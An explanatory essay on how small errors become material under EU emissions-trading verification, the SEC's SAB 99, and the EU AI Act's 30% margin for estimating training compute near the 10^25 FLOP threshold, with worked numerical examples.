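The report is therefore 27,600 tonnes too low. Adding the two errors separately gives only 27,000, because it doesn't apply the increase in the factor to the fuel that the operator left out. The difference is small here, but it grows with the errors. If both the fuel and the factor were 20% too low, the reported emissions would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the true amount, a shortfall of 36% rather than 40%. It is safer to recalculate the total from the corrected figures than to add up the effects of the individual mistakes.

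### Errors between two totals

Mistakes can also move emissions from one total to another. The EU and Swiss carbon markets are linked, and an airline that takes part in both submits one combined report. The European Commission tells verifiers to apply materiality to the EU and Swiss emissions separately, because the airline owes allowances under each system.

An airline might report 400,000 tonnes under the EU system and 10,000 under the Swiss one, but mistakenly include in the Swiss figure 800 tonnes from flights that belong in the EU figure. The Swiss figure is then too high by 8% of the reported amount, which exceeds its 5% level, while the EU figure is only 0.2% too low. If the verifier tested the combined total instead, the two errors would cancel.

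The Commission makes an exception if the Swiss emissions are below 1,000 tonnes and advises verifiers to apply materiality to the combined total, since a separate test could be disproportionate for such a small amount. An airline with 900 tonnes under the Swiss system could therefore assign flights to the wrong system without affecting the percentage, although the verifier would still have to ask for a correction if it noticed.

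The Commission also does not allow verifiers to combine data from several installations into one data set for sampling. A company with ten plants therefore can't use good records at nine of them to make up for bad records at the tenth.

### Errors that return every year

The materiality level is a percentage of the emissions in one reporting period, and Article 23 has no provision for adding up errors from several years. If the mill's emissions stay the same and it repeats its net error of 19,000 tonnes for five years, it leaves out 95,000 tonnes in total, almost a fifth of a year's reported emissions. On the net method, its error would not exceed 5% in any of those years.

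The main protection against this is the verifier's duty to follow up on problems reported the year before. The regulation defines a *non-conformity* as anything the operator does, or fails to do, contrary to its permit or its approved monitoring plan, which sets out how it will measure emissions. A missed calibration of the gas meter could be one. If last year's verification report mentioned it, this year's verifier must check whether the operator has corrected it. If the operator has not, the verifier considers whether that failure makes misstatements more likely, and reports that the non-conformity remains unresolved.

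The verifier follows up on last year's recommendations in the same way. According to the sampling note, it should also use the previous year's sampling results where possible and, over several years, test the data on every fuel and emission source in detail. A mistake in the data on a minor fuel could therefore go undetected for one or two verifications, but the verifier should eventually find it. A verifier who finds the same uncorrected error again could reasonably count the repetition among the circumstances that make it material, even if its size has not changed.

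### The four possible opinions

At the end of the work, the verifier gives one of four opinions under Article 27. It can declare the report satisfactory, which it may do only if the report is free from material misstatements. The other three are negative:

- The report contains material misstatements that the operator did not correct.
- The scope of the verification was too limited to provide enough evidence.
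- Non-conformities leave too much unclear for the verifier to conclude with reasonable assurance that the report is free from material misstatements.

The paper mill could receive any of them. If it corrects the gas and waste-fuel figures but leaves the duplicate shipload, it reports 507,000 tonnes, which is 8,000 too high. The error is about 1.6% of that total, so the verifier can declare the mill's report satisfactory unless it considers the error material for another reason. The verifier must describe the error in an annex to its own report. If the mill corrects only the coal entry, the remaining understatements exceed the materiality level and the opinion is negative.

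A verification is too limited in scope if, for example, the mill has lost its fuel invoices or refuses to hand over the meter's maintenance records. The verifier may also reach this opinion if the authority has not approved the monitoring plan, because the verifier then lacks a proper standard for its checks. The reported total may be correct in these cases, but the verifier can't establish that it is.

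Non-conformities lead to a negative opinion only if they cause a material error or leave the verifier too uncertain to rule one out. The European Commission gives the example of an operator that doesn't calibrate its measuring equipment. If an operator has only forgotten to update a contact person's name in its monitoring plan, the verifier reports the omission but can still be satisfied with the emissions data.

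In the Commission's template for the verification report, the verifier chooses between "verified as satisfactory", "verified as satisfactory but with comments" and "not verified". "Not verified" covers all three negative opinions. The verifier uses comments to point out matters that do not justify a negative opinion, such as a badly implemented calibration procedure that has not caused a material error.

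### What the authority does with the opinion

After a negative opinion, the authority must conservatively estimate the plant's emissions and enter the estimate in the registry, the electronic record of emissions and allowances. The verifier may not approve the operator's own figure in the registry.

The authority's estimate can cost the operator more than the correct total would have. If the paper mill corrects nothing and receives a negative opinion, the authority might add the 27,000 tonnes of understatements to the reported total but refuse to subtract the 8,000 tonnes of coal until it has proof of the double entry. The total would then be 507,000 tonnes instead of 499,000, and at €80 per allowance the mill would pay €640,000 for emissions that never occurred. Operators therefore have a good reason to document overstatements as well as understatements.

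The operator must give up the allowances by 30 September. If it gives up too few, it is named publicly and faces a penalty of €100 for each tonne not covered, an amount the European Commission says rises every year with inflation. If the authority sets the mill's emissions at 507,000 tonnes and the operator gives up only 480,000 allowances, the penalty is €2.7 million before the inflation adjustment.

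A satisfactory opinion doesn't necessarily make the reported figure final either. If the verifier lists uncorrected misstatements that it considers immaterial, the authority must assess them and tell the operator which corrections it requires. It may also make a conservative estimate but doesn't have to. So if the verifier lets the mill's errors cancel out and declares the report satisfactory, the authority can still correct the missing 19,000 tonnes. Whether it does depends on how it assesses the entries in the annex, whereas a negative opinion would have obliged it to replace the total.

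## Small errors that change a legal outcome

At the paper mill, larger errors mattered more. But an error of 1% can matter just as much as a large one if a plant's figures are close to a legal limit, because it may change the authority's decision.

The verification regulation covers such errors in two places. Under Article 3, a misstatement is material if the verifier thinks it could affect how the authority treats the report. The last paragraph of Article 22(3) also lets the verifier treat errors below the materiality level as material if their size, nature and "the particular circumstances of their occurrence" justify it.

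The second provision is wider, since it can cover an error that changes no decision, such as a small deliberate one, but it is optional because the verifier "may" use it. The definition leaves the verifier less choice, because an error is a material misstatement if the verifier believes it could change the authority's treatment. Neither provision lets the verifier excuse an error above 5% because it seems harmless.

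In practice, verifiers interpret "treatment" by asking whether an error could influence a decision by the authority. Read literally, the word would cover any difference in what the authority does. Every error would then be material and the 5% threshold would have no purpose, since an operator that leaves out a single tonne is asked for one allowance too few. The verifiers' test excludes the single tonne, though it still leaves borderline cases.

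### Production near the 15% line

The authority calculates a plant's free allowances from its production in earlier years. Under the emissions trading directive, it adjusts them only if average production over two years has risen or fallen by more than 15% from that earlier level.

Suppose a plant makes one product and used to produce 200,000 tonnes a year. It receives 0.7 free allowances per tonne, or 140,000 a year. Production then falls, and in the second year a clerk enters some output twice.

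| | Correct | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Output in year 1 (tonnes) | 171,000 | 171,000 |
| Output in year 2 (tonnes) | 168,000 | 169,680 |
| Two-year average (tonnes) | 169,500 | 170,340 |
| Change from 200,000 tonnes | −15.25% | −14.83% |
| Free allowances a year | 118,650 | 140,000 |

The clerk's error is 1,680 tonnes, or 1% of the year's output. The materiality level for this product is 5%, about 8,500 tonnes, so the error is too small to be material on size alone. But because of it, the plant keeps 21,350 allowances that it should have lost, worth €1.7 million at the €80 reference price. If the allocation followed production without the 15% threshold, the same error would be worth 588 allowances, or about €47,000.

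This error seems to clearly meet the second half of the definition, because the authority uses the report to decide whether to adjust the allocation, and the error reverses that decision. The year 2 figure also counts towards the next two-year average, so the error could affect a second decision a year later.

The operator gains here by overstating production, whereas in an emissions report it gains by understating emissions. An error in the other direction would also be material. If production had fallen by 14.83% but the report showed 15.25%, the authority would wrongly take away 21,350 allowances.

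At a plant whose production had fallen by only 5%, the same 1% error would not affect the allocation. If the operator left the error uncorrected, the verifier could treat it as immaterial.

Some data in these reports have no materiality level, so the verifier has to rely on judgement. One example is the product code, which helps determine whether a product counts as exposed to *carbon leakage*, the risk that production moves to countries with weaker climate rules. Exposed products get more free allowances, so an operator that reports the wrong code could receive the wrong allocation even if every tonnage in the report is correct.

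### Emissions near the limit for simpler monitoring

Plants that emit less than 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year qualify for lighter rules under Article 47 of the monitoring regulation. They may generally use the lowest accuracy tier and take fuel quantities from purchase records. They also don't have to submit the evidence behind their uncertainty assessment. The authority normally uses average emissions in the previous trading period to decide who qualifies. However, an operator whose emissions exceed 25,000 tonnes in a single year must notify the authority and submit a new monitoring plan.

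Suppose the operator of a small plant reports emissions of 24,900 tonnes but forgets to include 250 tonnes from heating oil burned in a spare boiler. The error is 1% of the reported total, well below the materiality level of 1,245 tonnes, and the missing allowances would cost €20,000. With the oil included, the total is 25,150 tonnes and the operator has to notify the authority.

The authority must still let the plant keep the lighter rules if the operator shows that emissions had not already exceeded the limit in the past five reporting periods and will not do so again. If the spare boiler ran only because the main one broke down, the plant probably keeps its simple monitoring plan, unless it also exceeded the limit three years ago.

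In the second situation, the error clearly affects a decision. In the first, the authority would probably make the same decision with or without the oil, but a correct report would require it to examine a question that the incorrect report hides. The definition requires only that the error "could" affect the treatment, so a cautious verifier would call it material in both situations. A stricter reader might object that Article 3 refers to the treatment of the report, while the decisions here concern the plant's future monitoring. The 15% case avoids this objection because the authority bases the allocation directly on the reported production.

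At the lowest tier, the permitted uncertainty at this plant is nearly 1,900 tonnes, so its true emissions may or may not have been above 25,000 tonnes. The omission still matters because the authority compares the limit with the figure from the approved method, which includes the heating oil.

### What verifiers consider besides size

Operators correct most errors near a legal limit before anyone has to decide whether they are material. The difficult cases are the errors that an operator can't or won't correct.

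Refusing to correct an error without a good reason counts against the operator. Verifiers also consider how long the error has lasted, how likely it is to recur, whether it was deliberate, and whether it comes from a breach of the monitoring rules. For example, a site that produces and imports 100 terajoules of heat a year has a materiality level of 5 terajoules. An error of 3.5 terajoules is probably immaterial if it comes from a misread invoice, but the verifier may well judge it material if it arises because staff ignore the approved calculation method and intend to keep doing so.

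Such errors are harder to find than to judge. In the production example, the reported average is only 340 tonnes above 170,000 tonnes, the level at which the fall reaches 15%. Overstating one year's output by 680 tonnes, or 0.4%, is enough to hide that the plant has reached that threshold. By the same calculation as for the delivery notes, a verifier who samples production entries at random would need to check about 750 to find an error of this size, compared with 59 for an error at the 5% level.

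Financial auditors don't normally search this closely. International auditing standard ISA 320, reproduced in *Determining Materiality and Performance* by the Belgian auditors' institute (IBR-IRE), states that auditors can't practicably design their checks to find every error that might be material because of its nature. But it adds that an error below the level they chose when planning the audit may still be material in the circumstances. An emissions verifier has an advantage because the 15% line is public. The verifier can work out in advance how close the plant is to it and, if necessary, compare the whole year's output with sales and stocks instead of taking a sample.

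### The 5% rule of thumb in company accounts

American accountants had a similar argument in the 1990s. Many companies and auditors assumed that an error below 5% was immaterial unless it involved something outrageous, such as theft by senior managers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the stock markets, objected to this practice in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), usually called SAB 99.

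In the staff's example, a company's errors together overstate its net income by 4% and its earnings per share by 2 cents, from 50 cents to 52. No item in the accounts is wrong by more than 5%, so the managers and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial. The staff answered that the managers and auditor may not assume this. A percentage is acceptable as a first step, but relying on it alone has no basis in accounting literature or law.

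Under the SEC staff's test, an error in a company's accounts is material if the correct figure would probably have changed a reasonable reader's judgement. The staff took this test from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, and found it to be the same in substance as the test the Supreme Court applies to investors. It differs from the EU test mainly in who the reader is. An emissions report has one main reader, the authority, while a company's accounts have thousands of readers who may want different things from them.

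The staff listed nine considerations that may make a small error material. Five of them involve some kind of line:

- The error turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse.
- It hides that the company missed the earnings that analysts expected.
- It affects whether the company complies with regulatory requirements.
- It affects whether the company complies with loan covenants or other contracts.
- It increases the managers' pay, for instance by qualifying them for a bonus.

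Suppose a company with sales of $500 million has lost $200,000 over the year. It counts $500,000 of January sales in December and reports a profit of $300,000. The error is 0.1% of sales, but investors may see a company that makes money quite differently from one that loses it. The same error is 167% of the reported profit. When profit is close to zero, almost any error is a huge percentage of it, so anyone who prefers to judge errors by percentage has to explain which total to use.

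*Loan covenants* are conditions that a borrower must meet throughout the life of a loan. A bank might require a company's short-term assets, such as cash and inventory, to be at least 1.5 times its short-term debts. If the debts are $100 million and the assets are $149 million, the company is in breach and the bank may be able to demand its money back. Overstating the inventory by $2 million raises the reported assets to $151 million and hides the breach. The error is only 1.3% of the assets and may hardly affect the year's profit, but a shareholder would want to know that the bank could call in the loan.

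Regulatory requirements are closest to the emissions examples. If an insurer must hold $50 million in capital but holds $49.8 million and reports $50.3 million, a 1% error hides that it has broken the law. Under the EU's rules for insurers, information for supervisors is material if omitting or misstating it could influence their decisions. The rules set no percentage threshold.

The analysts' forecast may matter in the SEC staff's example. If analysts expected 51 cents per share, the 2-cent error turns a disappointing result into a good one. The staff also advised companies to consider any strong market reaction they expect, although share prices alone are too crude a measure.

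The other four considerations don't involve a threshold. An error may hide a change in a trend, concern a part of the business that investors consider important, or conceal an unlawful transaction. The fourth consideration is how precisely anyone could have determined the figure. Accountants can usually determine unpaid bills more exactly than the cost of a pending lawsuit, so a $1 million error may be serious for the bills but trivial for the lawsuit. The EU emissions rules instead set aside permitted uncertainty before the verifier looks for misstatements.

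The SEC staff were also wary of letting errors cancel out. If revenue is materially overstated, an equal overstatement of costs doesn't repair the accounts, even though the profit is correct. They advised particular care when one error is in an estimate and the other is in an amount that accountants can measure exactly. EU verifiers generally subtract overstatements from understatements before comparing the result with the materiality level, but they are still expected to examine each error separately. At the paper mill, the SEC staff's approach would make it harder to offset the error from the duplicate shipload against the error from the faulty gas meter.

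### Errors made on purpose

SAB 99 grew out of a complaint about deliberate errors. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* recounts that SEC chairman Arthur Levitt had accused companies of intentionally recording errors within a percentage ceiling and then excusing them as too small to matter. A known, fixed threshold invites this, so anyone who sets one at 5% should expect some deliberate errors of 4.9%.

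For example, a category B plant might report 400,000 tonnes of CO2 and deliberately leave out 18,000. The omission is 4.5% of the reported total, so it passes the 5% test, and it saves the operator €1.44 million a year at the reference price. An honest mistake of the same size would leave the same number of allowances missing, but the verifier could expect the operator to correct it and would have less reason to doubt the rest of the report.

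The SEC staff's view is that intent does not automatically make an error material, but can be strong evidence that it is. Managers who adjust the accounts to improve reported earnings presumably believe that investors will notice the difference, so it would be odd for them to argue later that the error was immaterial. The same reasoning applies to the emissions plant, although its operator is more likely to be concerned with the price of allowances than with anyone's opinion of its report.

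A deliberate error can also be unlawful in the United States even if it is immaterial. Listed companies have a separate duty to keep records that are accurate "in reasonable detail". Whether a company has met this duty depends partly on how the error arose and what it would cost to correct. SEC staff quoted an earlier chairman, Harold Williams, who said that companies should not ordinarily spend thousands of dollars to conserve hundreds. An auditor who finds that a deliberate error is an illegal act must make sure that the company's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. This requirement applies even if other errors in the accounts cancel out the deliberate one.

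The American rules are more relaxed than the European ones about honest mistakes. A company doesn't always have to correct an insignificant clerical error, even if its auditor and managers know about it, whereas an operator in the EU ETS must always correct it. The European rule is simpler and leaves less room for argument about motives, but it makes operators spend time on errors of a few tonnes.

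### How SAB 99 has been used since

The bulletin expresses the views of SEC staff and is not a binding rule. In the SEC's announcement, chief accountant Lynn Turner described it as a reminder that broke no new ground. It has still had considerable influence. In 2000, a federal appeals court in New York found it persuasive in a case against Citizens Utilities. The lower court had dismissed the investors' claim because the disputed income was only about 1.7% of revenue, but the appeals court held that this percentage alone did not determine whether the income was material.

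SAB 99 still appears to be in force. Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, relied on it in 2022 when he addressed companies that were using qualitative arguments to explain why large errors did not matter. He warned that the larger an error is, the harder it becomes for such arguments to show that it is immaterial. SEC staff also ask companies to explain their materiality judgements in writing, more often when the errors are large in total or involve several issues.

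One securities lawyer did not accept SAB 99 as a general theory of materiality. He wanted the SEC to limit the bulletin to the point that a numerically small error can be material for qualitative reasons. As a young lawyer at the SEC, he had learned that the dollar that takes a company from a profit to a loss is material. SAB 99 treats such a change as one consideration among several.

### Judgement near a legal limit

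The qualitative test is attractive mainly because it depends on how the reader will use the report. A 1% error in production is worth €1.7 million at one plant and nothing at another, but a percentage threshold would treat both errors the same. Lowering the materiality level to 1% wouldn't help much, because verifiers would have to search for many harmless errors and could still miss a harmful one of 0.5%.

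The law sets many thresholds, and near any of them even a tiny error can be material. If a plant reports 24,999 tonnes, two missing tonnes are enough to put it over a 25,000-tonne threshold. But the test catches only errors that could change a decision, and few plants are close enough to a threshold for a small error to do that. In the production example, a 1% overstatement in one year raises the two-year average by about half a percent. That can hide a fall of slightly more than 15% or make a smaller rise look like one above 15%. Suppose that changes in production are spread evenly between −30% and +30%. The changes close enough to either limit for the error to matter cover about one percentage point out of 60, or roughly one plant in sixty. The real share may be higher, because operators have a reason to keep production just inside the limit.

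The design of a legal threshold also affects how much small errors matter. A plant's category depends on its average emissions over eight years, so a 1% error in one year moves that average by only about an eighth of a percent. The 25,000-tonne limit is more sensitive to small errors because it can take effect after a single year. To limit the consequences of small errors, an authority can use a longer average or adjust the allocation gradually.

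The complaint about judgement is harder to answer. When the Financial Accounting Standards Board considered numerical rules for materiality, one of the studies it reviewed found that auditors did not judge materiality uniformly. The Board still rejected a formula, because it thought no general standard could cover everything an experienced person would consider. That may be right for company accounts, but relying on judgement in emissions verification means that two similar plants might get different opinions from different verifiers. The operator also chooses and pays the verifier, who may be reluctant to fail a report over a 1% error when the regulation permits this but does not require it.

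Much of this uncertainty is avoidable in emissions reports, because the authority's thresholds are public. The verifier can calculate the result with and without the error and check whether the error moves the plant across a threshold. This requires a list of the relevant thresholds, which the authority could provide. Verifiers still need judgement for deliberate and repeated errors, and for cases like the spare boiler, where crossing a threshold obliges the authority to conduct a review but might not change its decision.

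## The 30% error margin under the EU AI Act

A small error can change which rules apply to a developer whose model was trained with close to 10^25 FLOP, much as it can for a plant whose production has fallen by almost 15%. The only tolerance the European Commission has set for training compute is the 30% margin for the estimate as a whole.

The 2026 revision of the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the 10^25 threshold. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes new prohibitions, stronger enforcement tools and later dates for high-risk AI systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* concludes that the Act's core requirements have not changed.

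The 30% margin comes from an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the Act itself. The download page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so developers have good reason to follow them.

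### What the margin allows

The Act places its duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a model (or has it developed) and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Paragraph 123 of the guidelines lets the provider estimate training compute by any method, as long as the estimate is, in the provider's "best judgement", accurate within 30% of the reported figure. The European Commission also expects the provider to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties.

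If R is the reported figure and C the true training compute, the rule is

0.7 × R ≤ C ≤ 1.3 × R

A provider that reports 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore believes that the true count is between 1.4 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^25.

The 30% is a share of the reported figure, so the rule is stricter on low estimates than on high ones. If training a model actually took 10^25 operations, the lowest acceptable report is 10^25 / 1.3, or about 7.7 × 10^24, which is 23% too low. The highest is 10^25 / 0.7, or about 1.43 × 10^25, which is 43% too high.

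The Commission explains the margin by the difficulty of obtaining precise estimates, for example before training is complete. At that stage the provider knows how many chips it has reserved but has to guess the utilisation and how long the run will take. Suppose it expects a utilisation of 40%, give or take a fifth, and a running time of 80 days, give or take a tenth. If both turn out at the top of their ranges, the count is 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 times the estimate, just outside the margin. If the two errors are independent, they will rarely both be that large, and the usual way of combining them gives

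√(20² + 10²) ≈ 22%

which is comfortably inside. The guidelines don't specify which calculation to use. They also don't specify how sure the provider must be. The EU ETS monitoring regulation defines uncertainty as a range that contains 95% of the likely values, so a meter with a permitted uncertainty of 2.5% should be further off than that only about one time in twenty. A 30% margin without such a figure could mean that the provider is almost certain of the range, or only that it thinks the range more likely right than wrong.

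After training, the provider has logs of chip-hours and knows how many tokens it used. This removes most of the guesswork from its compute estimate, but the margin stays at 30%. The emissions rules, by contrast, generally require an operator to measure more accurately if it can do so at reasonable cost.

### Whether the margin covers mistakes

The 30% margin limits how imprecise a method may be, as permitted uncertainty does for a fuel meter. It is large compared with the emissions rules, where even the lowest tier for fuel quantities allows only 7.5%. An operator must also prove that its meter is accurate, while the AI provider relies on its own judgement.

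It is less clear whether the margin also covers mistakes. Suppose a provider trains a dense language model with 120 billion parameters and counts 13 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

An engineer has left out a late training stage of 1.5 trillion tokens. Including it brings the total to about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 12% above the reported figure and over the threshold.

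The "overall" error margin in paragraph 123 could cover every kind of error or only the imprecision of estimates. The second reading seems better, because the margin's stated purpose is to allow for estimates that are hard to make precisely, and adding the omitted 1.5 trillion tokens to a sum is easy. The first reading would allow the omission, since the correct total is well within 30% of the reported one. But it would also, oddly, let a provider with an excellent method leave out almost a quarter of its training and still comply, while one with a rough method would have room for hardly any mistakes.

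Under either reading, the provider can't rely on the margin once it has found the omission. Its best judgement is then that training the model took 1.04 × 10^25 operations, so it has to notify the Commission.

The guidelines have no equivalent of the 5% or 2% materiality level, but they have a rough equivalent of the qualitative test. If the Commission has agreed to exempt a model above the threshold and it later emerges that the decision rested on "substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information", the provider must notify again, and the Commission may reverse its decision. A reported figure of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would probably count as substantially incorrect if the correct figure was 1.6 × 10^25, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold when it decides on an exemption. It probably would not if the correct figure was 1.2 × 10^25. Errors between these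 two sizes are a matter of judgement, and this test applies only to exemptions that the Commission has already granted.

### Reports close to 10^25 FLOP

If a provider reports between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP, the 30% range includes the threshold, so the true count could be on either side of it even if the provider followed the guidelines fully.

| Reported (FLOP) | 30% range (FLOP) | Threshold within range? | What the provider must do |
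|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24 | No | Monitor |
| 8.0 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes | Monitor |
| 9.8 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 to 1.27 × 10^25 | Yes | Monitor |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25 | Yes | Notify |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 to 1.95 × 10^25 | No | Notify |

The ten thousand chips in the earlier example, which reach 10^25 operations in 77 days, would be within this range from day 59 to day 110, a span of more than seven weeks.

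The last column follows paragraph 31 of the guidelines, which has no special rule for providers in this range. The provider must estimate the model's cumulative compute before it starts the main training run. If the estimate meets the threshold, the provider notifies the Commission. If not, it must closely monitor its actual and expected compute use during training and for as long as the model is in use. This choice depends only on the central estimate, and the provider doesn't have to add a safety margin, or guard band, to a figure just below the threshold.

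The same paragraph also contains a looser test, under which a provider may have to notify before training is complete if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. If the estimate is 9.8 × 10^24 and errors are equally likely in both directions, the chance that the true count exceeds 10^25 is not far below one half, which many people would call reasonably likely. If the estimate is 7.8 × 10^24, the true count exceeds 10^25 only near the very top of the error range, and hardly anyone would call that reasonably likely. A cautious provider with an estimate of 9.8 × 10^24 might therefore notify, although the instruction for estimates below the threshold calls only for monitoring.

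Monitoring matters in practice because a run can turn out larger than planned. Suppose a provider reserves 10,000 chips for 70 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second, and the provider expects a utilisation of 50%. The planned total is about 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so the provider doesn't notify. Three weeks into the run, its engineers see that utilisation is 56% and will probably stay there. The expected total is now about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP.

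The provider must notify within two weeks of learning that the model will meet the threshold, if it learns this before the threshold is met. In this example, it must notify by day 35, although the count won't pass 10^25 until day 69. It could also shorten the run by two days and stay below the threshold. The guidelines don't forbid this, and an authority could hardly object, since the model would really have used less compute.

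Later training also counts toward the threshold. If the provider stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^23 to improve the model a few months after release, the cumulative total is 1.01 × 10^25. The Commission treats a provider's later versions of a model as the same model, so the provider can't avoid the threshold by calling the improved version new.

### Two significant figures

A notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures, as in 2.3 × 10^25. It must also describe the method, including any approximations the provider made because it lacked precise information.

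Two significant figures are enough for most purposes but can mislead near the threshold. The Act's presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP. An estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 is over that limit and an estimate of 9.96 × 10^24 is under it, but both round to 1.0 × 10^25. The provider should therefore compare the unrounded estimate with the threshold before rounding it.

Rounding to two significant figures can change a training compute value just above 10^25 by up to 5%, which equals the materiality level for a medium-sized plant in the EU ETS. This is small compared with a 30% margin, but applying a 2% materiality level to training compute would require a third significant figure.

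### The margin at other thresholds

The annex on estimating compute also applies to the two other thresholds in the guidelines, and the margin has a larger effect at one of them.

The less troublesome threshold is 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. With a 30% error margin, an estimate between 7.7 × 10^22 and 1.43 × 10^23 leaves it unclear which side of the threshold a model is on. Two of the Commission's eight examples fall in this range, an image generator at about 1.1 × 10^23 and a language model with 600 million parameters at 1.3 × 10^23. This probably matters little, because the threshold is only indicative. The classification depends on whether the model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, whichever side of the threshold it falls on.

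The other threshold is a ratio. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, as a European Commission FAQ explains. Both numbers in the ratio are estimates, and each may be off by 30%. Suppose the original developer reports 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier uses 7.5 × 10^23, so the reported ratio is 25%. If the first figure is too low and the second too high, the true ratio could be

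(0.7 × 7.5 × 10^23) / (1.3 × 3 × 10^24) ≈ 13%

If the errors were reversed, it could be 46%. A true ratio of one third could be reported as anything between about 18% and 62%.

If one company made both estimates with the same wrong utilisation, the errors would cancel. But the modifier usually has to take the original figure from another company, whose errors are unrelated to its own. Crossing this threshold has fairly mild consequences, since for most models the modifier only has to document its changes and the new training data.

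### What happens above the threshold

A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. The provider files the notification through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The threshold matters even more to a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence. Below 10^25 FLOP, such a provider may be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, from supplying documentation to companies that build on the model and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. Providers of models with systemic risk get none of these exemptions. An open-source provider that reports 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP may have much less paperwork than one that reports 1.01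 × 10^25 FLOP, and the authority has fewer documents to check for mistakes. The guidelines still expect both providers to document how they estimated the compute.

The provider can argue in its notification to the Commission that its model lacks the capabilities the Act presumes. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details like the model's size and training data. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Existing or planned safeguards don't count as a reason for exemption, because the Commission regards them as part of managing a risk that still exists.

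The accuracy of the count also matters when the Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced, because it considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A reported 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is 20% over the threshold, but with the permitted 30% error, the actual compute could be anywhere from 16% under to 56% over. The Commission would therefore learn rather little from the reported excess alone. It would learn more from the documented uncertainties if the provider can show that its actual error is closer to 5%.

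The provider must comply with the duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties have applied since the model met the threshold.

### A count that turns out to be too low

Suppose a provider reports 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP in its documentation, doesn't notify the Commission, and later learns from a better analysis of its logs that the correct figure is 1.05 × 10^25. The original estimate was 7% too low, well within the 30% margin.

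The Act's threshold applies to the computation actually used, and the guidelines contain no guarantee that a provider with an acceptable estimate will avoid reclassification. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate it as a model with systemic risk, and the duties then apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The provider could therefore learn that it had already owed the Commission risk assessments for months.

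Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine providers that have acted intentionally or negligently. A provider would seem to have a strong defence if it documented a sensible method and notified the Commission as soon as it found the error. That defence would not seem to be open to a provider with the same 7% error that chose the lowest utilisation it could find and recorded no reason for it. Emissions verifiers similarly consider the cause of an error as well as its size, although under the Act the cause matters because of the conditions for a fine.

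The Commission can also designate a model whose actual training compute is below 10^25 FLOP if it judges that the model matches the most advanced ones in capability or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the amount of training data, benchmark performance and the number of users. In this case, the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

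The Commission's power to designate models makes an error in the count less serious, because a dangerous model can still come under the rules if its provider underestimates its compute. But the error still determines who has to act. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission and disprove a presumption, while for a model below it, the Commission must first notice the model and then justify a decision to designate it. Falling below the threshold is therefore a considerable advantage for the provider if the Commission has a small staff and many models to watch.

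### Who would notice

The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

Some of the requests concerned the safety and security of advanced models, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, the requests did not focus on how anyone had counted training operations.

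A future request could do so, because most providers must keep documentation of the computing resources they used. Each request must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The warning doesn't include the 30% margin or any other tolerance. A provider that gives the Commission its estimate, clearly labelled as such and with its uncertainty stated, has presumably given correct information even if the true count differs by 20%, but a wrong number of chips is incorrect information however little it changes the total.

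If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model. An evaluation would reveal a good deal about what the model can do but probably little about whether training it took 9.8 × 10^24 or 1.05 × 10^25 operations. Somebody would have to examine the training logs to determine that.

### Thresholds in American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25. The count includes later fine-tuning by the developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26, following amendments that brought it closer to the Californian law.

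Neither law states an allowed error for the count. A developer in California that estimates 9.8 × 10^25 operations, and knows the estimate could be 10% off, has no official margin to cite and no instruction to keep monitoring. California's law also covers developers that have started training and intend to use more than 10^26 operations. In covering planned compute, it resembles the European rule on estimates before training.

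Without a stated margin, a strict authority could hold the developer to the true count and make it bear the risk of any error in its estimate. A lenient one could accept any honest estimate, even one that was 40% too low, since no rule excludes it. With a stated margin of 30%, the developer at least knows how much accuracy the authority expects.

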